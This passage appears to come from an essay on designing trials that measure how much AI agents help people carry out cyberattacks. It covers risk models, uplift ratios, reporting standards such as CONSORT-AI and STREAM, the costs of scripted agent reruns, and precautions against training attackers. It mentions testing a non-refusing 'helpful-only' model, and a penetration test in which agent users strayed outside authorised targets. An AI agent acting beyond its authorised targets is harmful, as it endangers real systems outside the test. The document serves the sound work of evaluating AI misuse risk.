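Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the access effect for each skill group and roughly how many people in that group would use the model to attack. If the public already has an earlier model, scripted runs of that model would be a cheap way to measure how much of the improvement was already available to people who let the agent do everything.

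To forecast how many people will become capable of an attack, an analyst needs to know how success is spread across people. An average success rate of 20 per cent could mean that 20 people in 100 always succeed, or that all 100 succeed one time in five. There are 20 capable attackers in the first case, while in the second each of the 100 has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The variation between operators in the regression helps to distinguish these cases, which is one reason to give each person several tasks. The analyst must also weight the groups by their real sizes.

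A risk model needs a different figure again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model,

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate these factors without AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the late-2025 AI increased the expected harm. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

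These results rest on judgement instead of experiment. Nine of the 43 security experts approached took part, each making 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and revising them after discussion with the others. For the remaining eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times smaller. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions.

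They acknowledge that controlled uplift studies would be a better source, though expensive and impossible to run on the most capable state attackers. The trial could replace the guesses about what they call efficacy uplift, the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. This ratio is 8 for novices and 1.6 for experts in the first table, and 2 for both in the second.

A ratio is convenient in a model that multiplies its factors, but it does not transfer safely between tasks. If real novices already succeed 20 per cent of the time, multiplying by 8 gives an impossible 160 per cent. The trial's tasks therefore have to be about as hard as the attack in the risk model. The trial also needs a version of the AI that does not refuse, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of its dangerous abilities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation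 in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-arm trial that tested such a version, trained only to be helpful, as well as the ordinary Claude 3. Anthropic ran that trial in 2024 with 30 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Suppose AI multiplies novices' chance of success by 8, the number of attackers by 2 and the attempts per attacker by 1.5, and leaves the damage unchanged. Expected harm rises 24-fold, but the trial measures only the 8, so the rest of the risk model has to come from other sources. Murray and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide such increases among the factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its own increase, which here gives 65 per cent to the chance of success, 22 per cent to the number of attackers and 13 per cent to the attempts per attacker. The order in which these factors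 change doesn't affect their shares, but order does matter for a person and a model, because what one adds depends on what the other can already do.

### What researchers should report

To credit the right party, readers need to know exactly which model the participants used. CONSORT-AI, the main guideline for reporting medical trials of AI, adds 14 items to the usual list for randomised trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical trial reported 90 per cent of what the guideline recommends, but that trials consistently under-reported some items, including the version of the algorithm. A hacking trial that omitted the model's version could also score well on the checklist, but readers couldn't tell what had produced the result.

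*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI abilities. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the methods used to get the model to perform, the number of times each test was run and the uncertainty of the result. If evaluators compare the model with people, they should also report how they recruited those people and how the people's test differed from the model's. The standard is for chemical and biological benchmarks, not trials of people using AI, but all these items apply directly to the scripted arm.

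The CONSORT-AI item most relevant to operators is a description of the skills needed to use the system. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* lists it alongside the setting and the handling of inputs and outputs. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for small early studies in real clinics, has a similar item on the intended users, which appears in the checklist in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* names the evaluation of human factors as one of its four main concerns. A description is enough for researchers testing whether a tool works in a clinic, but those who want to attribute success to the model or the operator should also publish the participants' scores on both skill tests.

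CONSORT-AI also covers the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. In a hacking trial, that means reporting how often the agent was wrong and what the operator did about it. The report should also describe the crossover, including the order of the sessions, any gap between them and the possibility of carry-over. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* lists all of these items, and *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* found that few of the medical trials it reviewed had dealt with such matters.

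The most useful item in STREAM may be the one on falsification, where evaluators state which results would overturn their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. A company that expects operator skill to be irrelevant could commit to withdrawing that claim if experts add more than 5 points.

### Cost, speed and scarce experts

The full trial would be expensive, mainly because of wages. If skilled participants earn $150 an hour and the others $30, wages for the four sessions come to about $346,000, not counting the skill tests or the work of building 24 tasks. The scripted runs could be far cheaper. Claude Code solved all of RAND's challenges for less than $20, so 20 passes through a similar set would cost under $400. Harder tasks would cost more. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 480 runs at that price would come to about $81,000.

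Because of this difference, researchers could keep up with new models by keeping the tasks fixed and rerunning only the scripted arm. Sperisen and colleagues did something similar when they gave RAND's old challenges to newer agents. The scripted arm can be rerun as a benchmark, whereas one of Paskov's interviewees complained that an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun". Researchers can run many copies of a test network at once and get results within days.

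A rerun is more informative when the scripted success rate is high. Suppose the full trial gave the results in the second table, and a new model then raises the scripted success rate from 15 to 90 per cent. Novices with search succeed 10 per cent of the time, so they could gain 80 points by following the script, and a perfect operator could add only 10 more. A regulator could act on that result without waiting for another human trial. If the scripted rate rises only to 25 per cent, experts with the new model might succeed 65 or 90 per cent of the time, and finding out would require a new trial with experts.

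Solutions to fixed tasks can leak into a model's training data, so the researchers should keep the tasks private and hold a few in reserve. If a new model does much better on the old tasks than on reserve tasks of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked into its training data. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks for measuring uplift in hacking, and Paskov's interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks to spread the cost. A shared library is more likely to leak, so it would need a custodian, such as AISI, to run the tests for everyone.

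Experts are harder to get than funding, so the researchers can save experts' time by running the scripted arm first and giving experts only the tasks that the agent sometimes fails. They should then measure the agent again on those tasks with fresh runs, because some will have looked hard only through bad luck. AI companies could also learn from the staged releases they already make, as one of Paskov's interviewees suggested. If a company gave security firms access to a new model in random order, the firms still waiting would form a control group at little extra cost.

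### The risk of training attackers

A trial like this gives novices 16 hours of practice at breaking into systems, half of it with an expert adviser. If the model is already public, they could get the same practice at home, so the added danger is small. If the model is unreleased or lacks safeguards, the researchers should vet participants and have them work on site. Kelly and colleagues recommend offering the AI to the control group after a study. That is fair in most fields but would be a mistake with such a model. The crossover already removes most of the unfairness, since everyone gets a turn with the model.

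The test network must have no route to any real system, because people using an agent can stray outside the authorised targets without meaning harm, as happened in Yu and colleagues' penetration test.

Kelly and colleagues want researchers to share their data, code and prompts, but publishing full logs of successful attacks could give other attackers a manual. McCaslin and colleagues propose that evaluators leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds its own statement to the report. Researchers running a hacking trial could publish every success rate, the results of both skill tests and the general rules of the script, and have the outside body check the logs and task files.
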